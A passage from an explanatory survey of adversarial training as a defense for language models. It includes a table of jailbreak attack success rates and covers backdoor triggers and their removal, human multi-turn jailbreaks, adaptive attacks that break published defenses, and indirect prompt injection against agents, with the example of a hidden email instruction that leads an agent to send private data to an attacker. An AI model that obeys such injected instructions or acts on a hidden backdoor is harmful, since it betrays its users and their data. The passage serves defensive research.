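| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided text attack | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

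Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. Adversarial training reduced the remaining success rates by half or more and lowered the knowledge test score by about 2.6 points. The training used none of the text attacks, so these gains carried over to new kinds of attack. The table does not separate the effect of changing activations from that of changing embeddings.

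On Llama 2 7B, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It used over 700 times fewer passes through the model, but only about 36 times fewer processor hours. Sheshadri and colleagues found the trained Llama 3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but they found prompts that worked.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested backdoors, which make a model behave badly only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found in 2024 that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor. Training on prompts without the trigger may teach a model to behave well on those prompts but leave the backdoor in place. An attack on the activations can produce the bad behavior without the trigger, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that training against such attacks removed backdoors more effectively.

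### Later tests of the defenses

Automated single-prompt attacks missed many weaknesses that people could exploit over a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues had experienced testers spread their attempts over several messages. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defenses for which automated attacks had reported success rates below 10%. Latent adversarial training was among the defenses they tested.

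In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues retested twelve language-model defenses using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The twelve included filters and special instructions as well as trained models, so the result does not measure adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem in image defenses in 2020.

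Scoring adds another uncertainty, because it requires judging whether a model's answer is harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the judge and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. A language model's measured resistance can therefore be too low as well as too high, unlike robust accuracy for images. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods, changing the length of the answers could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%.

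Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has moved to worse-defined problems before solving the simpler ones. Progress was slow over a decade of work on small image changes, even though researchers agreed on how large the changes could be, the correct labels and the standard attacks. For language models, researchers disagree about what counts as harmful, an attacker can write almost anything, and no automatic attack is as dependable as PGD is for images. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

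Their argument is strongest for evaluation, because without a reliable attack, researchers can't tell whether a defense is better or their tests just miss its weaknesses. It is weaker as a forecast, because it's easy to check the outcomes of some language model security problems. For example, if a model reads an email containing hidden instructions, a tester can see whether it followed them and sent private data to the attacker.

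### Deployed systems

Indirect prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They matter most for agents, which are models that can act by sending messages, browsing websites or using other software. The user may be honest while the attacker controls only a web page or an email.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers ran automated attacks that kept improving their hidden instructions based on Gemini's responses. They used the successful attacks to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions and carry out the user's request. The attacks then succeeded less often, but some still worked. Several other defenses had looked effective until the researchers adapted the attacks to them. The researchers also found that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure. Similarly, Mazeika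 and colleagues had found no link between size and robustness within families of models. Google uses adversarial training as one of several layers of protection.

Anthropic also trains its Claude models to resist prompt injections by placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for not obeying them. In November 2025 it reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser with other safeguards in place, and it called this a meaningful remaining risk. Such rates depend heavily on whether they count attempts or attackers. If 1% of independent attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

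In December 2025 OpenAI described a similar process for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to invent new prompt injections, then trained the agent to resist those that worked. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be completely solved.

These companies' attacks work mainly by generating text and observing the result, so their experience is only weak evidence about whether training against gradient attacks would be enough. It suggests that adversarial training is useful in practice when developers keep finding new attacks. However, the companies are testing their own products, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

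In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST listed adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defense against adversarial examples that had proved resilient. It noted that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation. It also said that training against stronger attacks produces more resilient models. This fits the results for images better than those for Go, where KataGo learned to beat strong attackers but not their close variants.

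Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, with public comments due by December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and also covers how to manage the consequences of attacks. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.
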